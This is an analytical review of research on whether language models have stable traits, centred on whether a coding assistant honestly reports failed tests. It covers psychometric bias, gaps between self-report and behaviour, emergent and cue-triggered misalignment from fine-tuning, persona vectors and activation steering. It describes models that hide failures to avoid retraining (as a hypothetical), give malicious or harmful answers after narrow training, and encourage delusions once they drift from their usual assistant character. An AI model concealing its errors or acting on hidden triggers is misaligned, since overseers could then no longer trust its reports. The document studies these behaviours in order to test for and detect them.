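A model that very steadily plays an honest character may not be honest in other roles. Beckmann and Butlin cite a finding that a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model that had taken on the character more deeply did not. The programmer could test her assistant by asking it to talk like a boastful salesman while it works on a real patch. If it drops the boasting to report a failed test, as an actor playing Hamlet would drop the role to warn the audience of a fire, its honesty is not confined to the character it usually plays.

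A steady performance also doesn't show what produces it. Marks and colleagues imagine an actor playing Hamlet who makes the character call for higher pay for actors. Similarly, a network with its own aims might play the honest assistant faithfully except when reporting a failure would lead the company to retrain it. As long as only routine tests failed, its closing messages could match those of a network with no such aims.

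## What behavioural tests show about traits in language models

Testers can measure how steadily a model behaves without knowing what causes the behaviour. Most have used questionnaires and laboratory tasks that psychologists designed for people. On these tests, each model often appears to have a stable personality, but recent experiments suggest that much of this apparent stability comes from the form of the questions. Records of how models behave during tasks are better evidence of lasting differences between them, though so far not of differences in honesty.

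### A trait as a score

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define a trait entirely by behaviour. A tester collects pairs, each made up of a context *c* and the model's response *r*, and applies a measure *M* that turns the whole collection into one score *s*:

> *M*((*c*₁, *r*₁), …, (*c*ₙ, *r*ₙ)) = *s*

For the coding assistant, *M* could be the percentage of failed tests that it mentions in its closing messages. A trait is then a particular score *s*, such as 95%, and a character is a list of scores on several measures. A model has the trait consistently, over a given mix of contexts, to the extent that its scores in repeated samples stay close to *s*, as measured by their mean squared deviation from it. If five samples give 93%, 95%, 96%, 94% and 97%, the squared deviations from 95 are 4, 0, 1, 1 and 4, and their mean is 2.

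This definition specifies the mix of contexts, as any claim about a disposition should. But it measures only whether the score repeats across samples from that mix. An assistant that mentions 95% of failures in chat and 30% in long tasks will score close to 62.5% in every large sample with equal numbers of both, so it will count as consistent. The score's standard deviation also depends on the score itself. If each of 100 independent messages is frank with probability *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100), which is about 2 percentage points when *p* is 0.95 and 5 when it is 0.5. A model can therefore look more consistent merely because its score is closer to 0% or 100%, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge for one of their measures.

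Their results are now mostly of historical interest, because they tested models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but one of their methods is still useful. To find out whether a model intends an outcome, they check whether its response changes once the outcome is certain to happen anyway. For example, a model that advises a user with a headache to take a painkiller should give different advice if she has already taken one. The strongest models of the time adapted on nearly all of the multiple-choice questions. Similarly, a coding assistant that mentions a failed test in order to inform the programmer should say less about it once she has shown that she knows.

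### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

Suppose a questionnaire on honesty contains the statements "I tell users about my mistakes" and "I leave my mistakes out of my reports". An honest respondent should agree with the first and disagree with the second. A model that agrees with both has a response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale regardless of the statement. Its answers are systematic, but they don't measure its honesty. If the questionnaire contained only statements of the first kind, this bias would give the model a high honesty score.

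Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, looked for this bias in 56 models. They tested 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. They used 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures a single trait. Five came from a 300-item personality questionnaire, and the other 24 measured willingness to take risks, some by asking about it and some by offering choices between gambles. These choices can be biased too, since a model may tend to choose whichever gamble is labelled B. A fair task therefore labels the risky gamble B in some problems and A in others.

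They describe a respondent's answer to one item as:

> *x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), *θ* is the respondent's level of the trait, *b* is the bias and *ε* is noise specific to the item. The sign *k* is +1 for a forward-worded item, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-worded item.

Over many items the noise nearly averages out. Putting the two values of *k* into the equation gives the respondent's expected average on forward items, *F*, and on reverse items, *R*:

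> *F* = *θ* + *b*
>
> *R* = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. This gives an estimate of each:

> *θ* = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2
>
> *b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

Suppose a respondent averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.8 on the reverse items. The trait estimate is the midpoint plus half the difference between the two averages, 3 + 0.2 = 3.2, which is barely above the midpoint. The bias estimate is the mean of the two averages minus the midpoint, 4.0 − 3 = 1.0, so the respondent leans a full point towards agreement whatever the item says. A tester who used only the forward items would report a high trait score of 4.2, while one who used only the reverse items, scored so that 5 becomes 1, would report a low score of 6 − 3.8 = 2.2.

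The same reasoning shows how much of the variation among respondents comes from bias. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with a high *F* will have a low *R*. If they differ mainly in bias, those with a high *F* will have a high *R* as well. Let *V*(*θ*) and *V*(*b*) be the variances of the trait and the bias, and suppose that the two are unrelated and that the noise is negligible. Then *F* and *R* each have variance *V*(*θ*) + *V*(*b*), and their covariance is *V*(*b*) − *V*(*θ*). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives their correlation, *ρ*:

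> *ρ* = (*V*(*b*) − *V*(*θ*)) / (*V*(*b*) + *V*(*θ*))

Adding 1 to both sides and halving gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

> *V*(*b*) / (*V*(*θ*) + *V*(*b*)) = (1 + *ρ*)/2

Meyer and colleagues applied this to the five personality scales, using the answers of 20,993 people for comparison:

| | Correlation between forward and reverse averages | Share of variation due to bias |
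|---|---|---|
| People | −0.82 to −0.69 | 9–16% |
| Models | +0.61 to +0.81 | 81–90% |

Five of the models gave the same answer to every item, but the correlations stayed positive when the researchers left those models out. Among the open-weight models, larger ones had only slightly less bias, and the trend was not statistically significant for any of the five traits. Across the instruments with enough items of both kinds, the proprietary models had an average bias of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open-weight models and 0.09 for the average person. There were only ten proprietary models, which is too few for a firm comparison.

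Bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Psychologists often judge a scale by whether its items correlate after reversing the scores on the reverse items. If respondents differ in bias, their answers to the forward items rise and fall together. But reversing the scores on the reverse items also flips the sign of the bias, so these items correlate negatively with the forward ones. A ten-item scale with five items of each kind has 20 pairs of the same kind and 25 mixed pairs. If respondents differ only in bias, the positive and negative correlations nearly cancel out, leaving an average slightly below zero.

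The models' answers closely fitted this prediction. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items. On instruments with few or no reverse items, that average was 0.61, which most researchers would take as good evidence of a trait. On balanced instruments it was about zero. The corresponding correlation for people was −0.41, and their answers were still consistent on the balanced instruments.

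These percentages concern differences *between* models, so they do not mean that bias determines 81–90% of any one model's answers. They are also compatible with a strong trait that every model shares, but there is little evidence of one, because the models' estimated trait levels cluster near the midpoint of each scale.

A model's bias towards one end of the scale is fairly stable, especially within one questionnaire. It is therefore a disposition, but "extraverted" and "cautious" are the wrong words for it. Meyer and colleagues doubt that sycophancy explains the bias, partly because some models favour the high end of the scale and others the low end.

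They conclude that the published profiles are products of the instruments, but they do not claim that models have no dispositions. Items such as "I like to go to parties" may not suit a language model, and instruments designed for models might find stable traits where these did not.

### What models report about themselves and what they do

A balanced questionnaire can still collect false answers. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), for example, uses questionnaires and concludes that models' profiles are relatively stable. It does not check the models' answers against their behaviour, so the stability it reports is only in how models describe themselves.

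*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared self-descriptions with behaviour in 12 post-trained models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models filled in questionnaires on the five main personality traits and on self-regulation, then performed tasks adapted from psychology. To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave a model a moral dilemma with no agreed solution, then presented it again with a user's contrary opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer. Other tasks measured risk-taking, stereotyping and honesty, which was judged mainly by whether a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

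About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Instructions to be agreeable greatly raised the models' self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on their sycophancy. Post-training made six smaller models' descriptions of their personality about 40% less variable than those of their base versions. Training can apparently make a model's description of itself more consistent without making it more accurate.

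The questionnaires might be at fault because they measure broad traits, which predict particular acts poorly in people too. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about specific attitudes and intentions, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a risky card game. They tested each model in 54 settings that differed in the system prompt, the randomness of the output and other details. The models answered the questions and did the task in a single conversation in some tests and in separate conversations in others.

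| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one arrangement and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

The figures are correlations across each model's settings, averaged over the models. For sycophancy, a model's self-report predicted its behaviour only while the questionnaire was still in the conversation. The researchers conclude that the questions had influenced the behaviour rather than revealed an existing tendency. In some models the influence was very regular. For Qwen 235B, the correlation between sycophancy in the two arrangements was −0.96, so the settings that made it more sycophantic in one made it less so in the other. This pattern is predictable, but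 calling the model either sycophantic or independent without mentioning the conversation would be misleading.

Stereotyping was the most repeatable behaviour, but a model made more stereotyped associations in settings where it expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes. Honesty gave the most encouraging result, though the task again concerned confidence about factual questions, not the admission of mistakes. When the researchers pooled all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-report and behaviour in separate conversations.

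The trouble might also lie in using concepts designed for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 items about things language models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their answers formed five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models also responded to 20 ordinary requests five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of these responses for the same five qualities.

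The average correlation between a model's description of itself and people's ratings of it was 0.09. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, though that figure is uncertain because there were only 25 models. For guardedness, the quality that people rated most reliably, it was −0.14. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as far more guarded than most. People's ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with ratings by a panel of three language models, so they were not just noise.

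On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings from the panel of language models but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. Contreras regards this as suggestive but not established, because the number of models was small. If the pattern holds, a tester who uses one language model to grade another may confirm the second model's favourable account of itself when human raters would not.

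A programmer therefore learns little when her coding assistant tells her that it reports failed tests. If she asks in the same conversation as the work, her question may also change what the assistant does next, and she will then know even less about how it behaves when nobody asks.

### Rewording and long conversations

Repeating a question can give a false impression of stability. When Contreras gave the same models the same items again, their scores on the five factors hardly changed, with correlations between runs of at least 0.965. But the questionnaire included both direct statements and scenarios meant to measure the same tendencies, and the models' rankings on the two were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.067. The scenarios differed in format as well as wording, with four options instead of a five-point scale. Whatever caused the mismatch, someone who used only one kind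 of item would have seen very steady scores and no sign that the other kind would rank the models differently.

A model's earlier messages can also affect its behaviour, because they become part of its context. Ward and colleagues call a trait stationary if its distribution stays the same throughout a conversation, and reflective if its expected score matches the model's earlier behaviour in that conversation. They tested this by starting conversations with ten questions and answers chosen to vary in harmfulness or truthfulness. GPT-4 remained equally harmless whatever the earlier answers were, while the older model davinci became more harmful after harmful ones.

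GPT-4's average truthfulness score changed little after ten untruthful answers, but its scores varied more from sample to sample. After longer runs of such answers, GPT-4 became less truthful, while the weaker models did not. Ward and colleagues suggest that only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern and continue it. Current models need their own tests, but this result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will be steadier.

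If a model's candour partly reflects the candour of its earlier messages, tests in fresh conversations will overstate it. Suppose the coding assistant mentions a failure with probability 0.95 at the start of a conversation or after a frank message, but with probability 0.20 after a message that left a failure out. In the long run, the share of frank messages, *q*, satisfies *q* = 0.95*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.80. The omissions would also come in runs averaging five messages. A tester who starts a new conversation for each message would find a rate of 95% and never see these runs.

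### Differences between models that do repeat

Stronger evidence of stable differences comes from watching models work. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 published records of models carrying out tasks such as software engineering, research and customer dialogue. They analysed a balanced sample of 27,803 records, covering 80 models and 50 harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). From each record they calculated up to 318 features of the model's actions, such as how often it planned and what it tended to do next, and of its choice of words.

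They first subtracted the average effect of each task and each harness. A feature then had to pass three tests to count as trait-like:

- *Stability.* Two random halves of a model's records on the same kind of task had to give similar averages, with a reliability of at least 0.7.
- *Consistency.* Differences between models on one kind of task had to carry over to other kinds, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
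- *Discriminability.* Differences between models had to account for at least 10% of the remaining variation.

Seventy-nine features passed, and a factor analysis reduced them to six dimensions. Two concern actions (planful and deliberate) and four concern language (talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were the most planful, and GPT-5.1 was the least. The six dimensions were barely correlated with the models' self-reports on a personality questionnaire (the average absolute correlation was 0.11).

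This is good evidence that models differ in their style of work and that some of the differences carry over from one kind of task to another. The six dimensions could reflect common causes or merely summarise habits that occur together, but either way they are useful for prediction. They are less useful for predicting a single run, because a feature could pass the third test even if 90% of the variation lay between runs of the same model. Three-quarters of the features failed at least one test, so most of what Zhao and colleagues measured did not behave like a trait by their standards.

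Subtracting one average for each harness also cannot represent a model that is careful in one harness and careless in another. The labels need caution too, because "responsible" describes a pattern of word use, and a model could write that way while concealing a failed test. None of the six dimensions measures whether a model's final message matches what happened. But the records contain the tools' output as well as the model's messages, so a researcher could look for every failed test in the output and check whether the model mentioned it.

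### Recognising a character

Users may notice a regularity in a model's behaviour before testers can measure it. Some people who talk to Claude every day believe they can recognise a response as "so Claude" even when the subject and wording are new. Loi argues that a real character would be the best explanation if these people were right and their judgments came in degrees, held across different kinds of task, applied to unfamiliar responses and persisted when they weren't told which model wrote each response. Character here means an organised set of dispositions that shape what the model treats as important, how it evaluates those things and how it develops a reply.

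This kind of argument is only as strong as the case against rival explanations, and Loi lists many. People might be responding to the Claude name, a few catchphrases or an online stereotype, or remembering examples they happen to have seen. The length or subject of a response could reveal its source, as could the system prompt or habits that a company trains into all its models. The user may also have drawn out the style. Some of these explanations, such as the influence of the system prompt, are compatible with a real character.

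Loi proposes a blinded test to separate the possibilities. The testers would specify a model version, remove its name and familiar phrases from its responses, and mix those responses with others from different sources. Raters would judge how typical of Claude each response was, using tasks and responses that were not used to design the test. Their agreement would have to exceed a suitable baseline. He reports no results from such a test, so his conclusion remains conditional.

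Suppose raters try to match 400 responses to the four models that wrote them, with 100 from each, so that guessing would be right 25% of the time. At first they get 70% right. The testers then remove catchphrases and make the responses equally long. If accuracy falls to 27%, the raters had been relying almost entirely on catchphrases and length. If it falls only to 55%, they are also recognising something more general.

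That might still be only a style. Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary word choice differs between models across many tasks, so raters could succeed by picking up small differences in vocabulary. To support a claim about character, the raters would also have to predict something beyond the wording, such as which weakness in a business plan the model will treat as the most serious. Loi accepts this requirement, writing that without successful predictions about new cases, "character" merely redescribes the recurring pattern.

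Even a complete success would show little about honesty, because raters need the test log to judge it, whereas they can recognise a style from the text alone.

### Testing whether an assistant reports its own errors

To test the claim that a coding assistant reports its own errors, one would therefore compare its messages with the log. One would also include runs in which nothing went wrong. These do the same job as the reverse-worded items in a questionnaire, because an assistant that always warns of possible failures would otherwise get a perfect score. Consider two invented assistants:

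| | Reports a failure when a test failed | Reports a failure when every test passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant P | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Assistant Q | 90% | 2% | 88 points |

P looks slightly better if the tester counts only the runs with failures. But most of P's warnings come from a general habit of warning, so a programmer learns much less from a warning by P than from one by Q.

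The errors should range from failed tests and unreadable files to skipped checks and mistakes in earlier answers. The way the programmer asks for the work and the form of the reply should also vary. If the assistant has to choose between labelled options, the frank one should be labelled A in half the trials and B in the other half. Some errors should come at the start of a fresh conversation and others after hours of work, including some after a message that already left something out. The system prompt, the tools and the assistant's incentive to keep quiet should vary too; for example, the user might be hoping for good news. Some tasks should look like ordinary work, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

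Such a test is large but feasible. Four kinds of error, each with a matching error-free case, give eight cases. Combining these with three conversation lengths, three system prompts and two ways of asking gives 144 combinations, and running each one 50 times gives 7,200 runs. If the true rate of reporting in one combination is 90%, the rate observed in 50 runs will usually fall within about 8 percentage points of it. A language model could do most of the grading if people check a random sample of its verdicts against the logs.

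The testers should publish the rate for each combination, not just an overall average. They should also set some combinations aside, including one whole kind of error, and write down their predictions for these before seeing the results. If the assistant reports nearly every error except when the system prompt asks for short and positive messages, the programmer can rely on its reports in products without that instruction, as long as her work resembles the tasks in the test.

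## What training experiments and internal measurements add

Even a thorough record of an assistant's messages cannot show whether its habits of candour are connected inside the network. Researchers can learn something about the causes by retraining a model on one kind of behaviour, or by altering the network's activity while it runs, long before anyone can explain the behaviour from the parameters.

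### Bad code and everything else

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, describes the set as 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. After this training the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's group called the effect "emergent misalignment". *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the questions contained cues that resembled the coding tasks.

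The original experiment had two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The second control is more informative because the model learned to write the same flawed code but behaved normally elsewhere. The broad misalignment therefore seems to have depended on what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

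Wang and colleagues found the same effect after training models on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct advice in the same areas did not cause it. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which the model never sees a bad example written by someone else.

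Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the experiment on four open-weight models with medical, legal and security advice. Models trained on subtly harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for models trained on sound advice. Each model answered eight questions 30 times each, and another language model judged the answers, so these rates are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

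The effect is also easy to weaken. When half of the training examples were ordinary chat, *Activation Oracles* (2025) found clear misalignment in only one of six fine-tuned models, at 18%, give or take 8 points. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. They found signs that a model's internal activity on a question before the bad training helps predict how badly it will answer that question afterwards.

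Dubiński's group, which includes Betley and is led by the researcher Owain Evans, then asked whether such dilution removes the misalignment or hides it. They put the same kinds of question to the models with and without a cue from the training data:

| Training | Misaligned answers without a cue | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes (GPT-4o) | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions about the sea or seafood |
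| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4% | 25% when the answer must look like code |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats (GPT-4o) | Near 0% | 0.4% when the answer must look like code |
| Insecure code that users asked for (GPT-4.1) | Near 0% | 7.1% when the question mentions teaching a class |

The last row weakens the original control. A legitimate purpose made the misalignment much rarer in GPT-4.1 but did not eliminate it. In GPT-4o the corresponding figure was only 0.3%. The first row describes a model that gives sensible advice about making money until the user mentions the maritime industry. It has a stable if–then profile, like the children at Mischel's summer camp, but nobody would think to test for that condition. A coding assistant could similarly learn to be evasive on one sort of project if its training data included a few hundred evasive messages, all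 from that sort of project.

### What the spread shows about traits

If one trait underlies a model's good conduct in many areas, damaging that conduct in one area should damage it in the others. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one area makes it behave badly in others, fits this prediction. Its reversal does too. When Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, nearly all of the misalignment disappeared. Training on a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

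In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Evans offered another explanation of these results, based on the character the model is simulating. Training text contains many people who are malicious in general and very few who secretly sabotage code but are kind and honest in everything else. Suppose there are ten of the first kind for every one of the second. Both would write the insecure code, so 6,000 examples of it leave the odds at ten to one in favour of a generally malicious character. When the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, a helpful person would also write it, and helpful people are much more common than either of the other kinds. Evans added that nobody has a full explanation, since networks can also learn narrow habits without generalising them.

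On this reading, the model has learned from text which behaviours go together in people, so training it on one of them produces the others too. The model could have learned these patterns in human character without its own conduct coming from a trait.

Another experiment by Evans's group supports this reading. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. None of the 90 was about politics. When a question used the same format as those answers, the model sometimes gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political aims. Enjoying Wagner and wanting to expand Germany are connected here only because both were true of one man, so the effects of training can spread along associations that no common trait explains.

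Vetter and colleagues looked for the source of these associations. They identified internal features that cause misalignment and searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. Many of these documents were about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning a model on the human-written documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from them did so up to 10.4% of the time. In the same model, the figure was 4.0% for questions and answers written from random documents. One interpretation they offer is that the training attaches an existing character to the role of assistant rather than teaching a new one. The link to villainous texts is only suggestive, because the documents came from a public collection that may differ from the models' original training data.

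The two readings are compatible. A network might have learned from its training text what candid people are like, and then produced all its own candid messages from that one representation. Its honesty would have a common source, but that source might also carry accidental associations from the text. To see how far these associations extend, a tester could retrain one copy of the coding assistant to conceal failed tests and another to report them. Both readings predict that the first copy will also become less frank about files it hasn't opened. If it also becomes boastful and recommends tax fraud, the training has probably made it play a stock character. If it only becomes more misleading, the training has damaged something closer to honesty.

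Even that result would concern only what happened during retraining. The assistant's earlier good conduct might have come from a dozen separate habits, and the training might then have added a single influence that overrode them all. Similarly, a new owner can ruin every department of a firm even if the departments had run well for unrelated reasons. A result from Wang and colleagues points to separate layers of this kind. The model they repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one they repaired with secure code, although both had nearly stopped giving malicious answers.

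### Training a character on purpose

Developers also train models to have a chosen character, and researchers have tested how firmly such a character holds. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open-weight models 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each character, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model answered prompts while following these statements, and training moved the small model towards those answers and away from its own usual ones. They then trained the small model on 12,000 reflections and conversations it had written in character.

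In a test of the result, models answered 500 questions, each with one of eight added instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally. A separate program then tried to identify the character from each answer. Models that had received their character through a system prompt often reverted to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Training preserved the character best, on average, across the three models tested.

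A second test began with a reply that the original model had written in its ordinary voice. The trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more." The program scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1 at identifying the character in the three models. Without the second stage of training, in which the models wrote about themselves, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84, so that stage had made the character harder to dislodge.

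This is good evidence that training can change a model's default behaviour and not merely teach it to play a role. But the program checked whether an answer *sounded* like the character. One of the 11 characters, called "flourishing", was a candid assistant that tells hard truths. Training for this character lowered one model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 54.7% to 47.9% and another's from 45.9% to 42.9%. The third model's score barely changed. TruthfulQA does not test whether a model admits its mistakes, and all three models were small. Still, a model can learn to sound candid, and keep doing so under pressure, without becoming more accurate.

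### How to build a persona vector

Instead of retraining a model, researchers can measure and change its internal activity. At each layer, the network represents every piece of text as a list of numbers, its activations. There are usually thousands of numbers in the list, and one can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed a way in 2025 to find a direction in this space that goes with a trait, which they called a persona vector. Loi describes the method in outline, and Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, give the details of a similar one. Applied to candour, it would go roughly like this:

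1. Write some instructions that call for candour, such as "report every problem", and others that call for the opposite, such as "keep problems to yourself".
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both sets of instructions, and discard any answers that do not show the intended behaviour.
3. At one layer, average the activations over all the frank answers, and separately over all the evasive ones.
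4. Subtract the evasive average from the frank one. The difference is the persona vector.

Suppose that the layer had only two numbers, and that the averages were (4, 6) for frank answers and (1, 2) for evasive ones. The vector is then:

> *v* = (4, 6) − (1, 2) = (3, 4)

The vector (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing it by its length gives *u* = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and a length of 1.

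To *monitor* the trait, the tester measures how far a new activation lies along this direction, by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The frank average scores 4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.2, and the evasive average scores 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2, so the halfway point is 4.7. If the activation is (2, 3) while the assistant writes a closing message, the score is:

> 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6

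This is nearer to the evasive average, which is a warning that the message may leave something out.

To *steer* the model, the tester adds a multiple of the direction to the activation and lets the network carry on from the altered numbers. Adding 2*u* gives:

> (2, 3) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 4.6)

The new score is 5.6, on the frank side of the halfway point. The tester would normally do this at every piece of text. Subtracting a multiple pushes the model the other way.

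The vector contains whatever differed between the two sets of answers, including differences the tester didn't want. Suppose the first number tracks only the length of an answer and the second only its candour. The frank answers were longer because they listed more problems, so the vector (3, 4) mixes length and candour. Adding 2*u* raises the length number by 1.2 and the candour number by 1.6. If the tester compared frank and evasive answers of equal length, the difference would be (0, 4), and steering would not change length. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which unwanted differences the vector contains.

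### What steering has changed

Loi reports that Chen and colleagues could sometimes predict and alter traits such as sycophancy, "evil" and a tendency to make things up in open-weight models. Maiya and colleagues note that Chen's group found stronger steering lowered models' scores on standard ability tests. In Maiya and colleagues' own comparison, steering for sarcasm sometimes produced rants in capital letters with long chains of hyphenated words. Another model, comparing pairs of answers, rated the trained characters more coherent than the steered ones in 78%, 94% and 82% of cases for the three models.

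Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few "features". Each feature has its own direction, so researchers can steer the model by adding or subtracting it. Wang and colleagues found ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. The strongest was most active on speech by morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the normal model malicious, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, too few to produce misaligned answers in the tests.

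That early rise suggests that internal measurements could warn of behaviour that tests have missed. But the features did not correspond neatly to traits. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts without reducing its factual accuracy, while steering with a sarcasm feature did reduce it. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice misbehaved in different ways, and none of these patterns matched the effect of any single feature.

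Vetter and colleagues steered four open-weight models with 126 features that looked relevant, and only 25 of the features produced misalignment. To check whether disturbing the network was enough to cause this, they also steered three of the models with random features. These produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2–5% for the features that looked relevant. The choice of feature therefore matters.

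### The direction of the default assistant

Lu and colleagues mapped a much wider range of characters. They had three open-weight models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and swarm, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the models' ordinary assistant. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were among the closest, and bards, hermits and ghosts were among the furthest. The researchers subtracted the average for all the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

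Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen 3 32B was given the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the laboratory that developed it, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant end made the models harder to corrupt with prompts that assign them an evil role. Without steering, these prompts succeeded 65–89% of the time.

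They also measured how far models move along the axis in conversation. The models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks but drifted away when users described emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. In some simulated conversations, the models then encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts. The user's latest message predicted a model's position well but hardly predicted the change from its previous position. A model's position on the axis therefore largely reflects the current state of the conversation and does not by itself measure a lasting trait.

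To limit the drift, the researchers set a minimum score and corrected only activations that fell below it. In the two-number example, a minimum of 5 would move the activation (2, 3), which scores 3.6, by 1.4*u* to (2.84, 4.12), which scores 5. An activation that scored 6 would not change. In two of the models, this method reduced harmful answers to the wicked-role prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. It seems gentler than constant steering because it does nothing while the model behaves as usual.

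An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant end of the axis, but a model playing the demon gave more harmful answers, so being close to that end is not the same as being good. The finding that coding tasks keep models near their default character should give the programmer some reassurance, but the axis does not measure whether a model in that character mentions failed tests.

### From steering to normal cause

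Steering shows that changing a model's internal activity along a direction can change a trait, which is the kind of evidence that interventionists about causation look for. But it does not show that the direction produces the trait when nobody is steering, just as the fact that aspirin relieves headaches does not show that a lack of aspirin causes them.

When Vetter and colleagues steered a misaligned model by adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.5% to about 1%. It would be odd to conclude that a lack of polite uncertainty had made the model malicious. The researchers also found that the features whose activity had risen most in bad training were not the ones with the largest effects in steering, and that a feature's power to cause misalignment did not predict its power to remove it. If steering reliably identified the normal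 causes of behavior, these measures should agree much better.

Steering can also produce behaviour that does not otherwise occur. By steering with one feature, Vetter's group made a model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, while the highest rate from bad training in any of their models was 35%. Loi raises the same possibility for character. If steering along a direction makes a model behave in a recognisable way, but the unsteered model shows no such character in controlled tests, the steering may have created that character or merely added some surface habits.

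Better evidence would come from interfering with the direction while the model is behaving normally. In the two-number example, a tester could adjust every activation so that its score is 4.7, the halfway point. An activation of (4, 6) would become (2.5, 4), and scores would no longer differ between frank and evasive runs. Suppose the assistant usually reports 95% of failed tests. If the figure falls to 50% after the adjustment, the direction probably contributes to its normal candour. If it stays at 95%, the assistant does not need the direction, but it might still use it normally, since other parts of the network may take over when the direction is blocked. The tester should also keep any steering within the range of scores that occur naturally, here roughly 2 to 7, because a change of 20 might show only how a badly disturbed network behaves.

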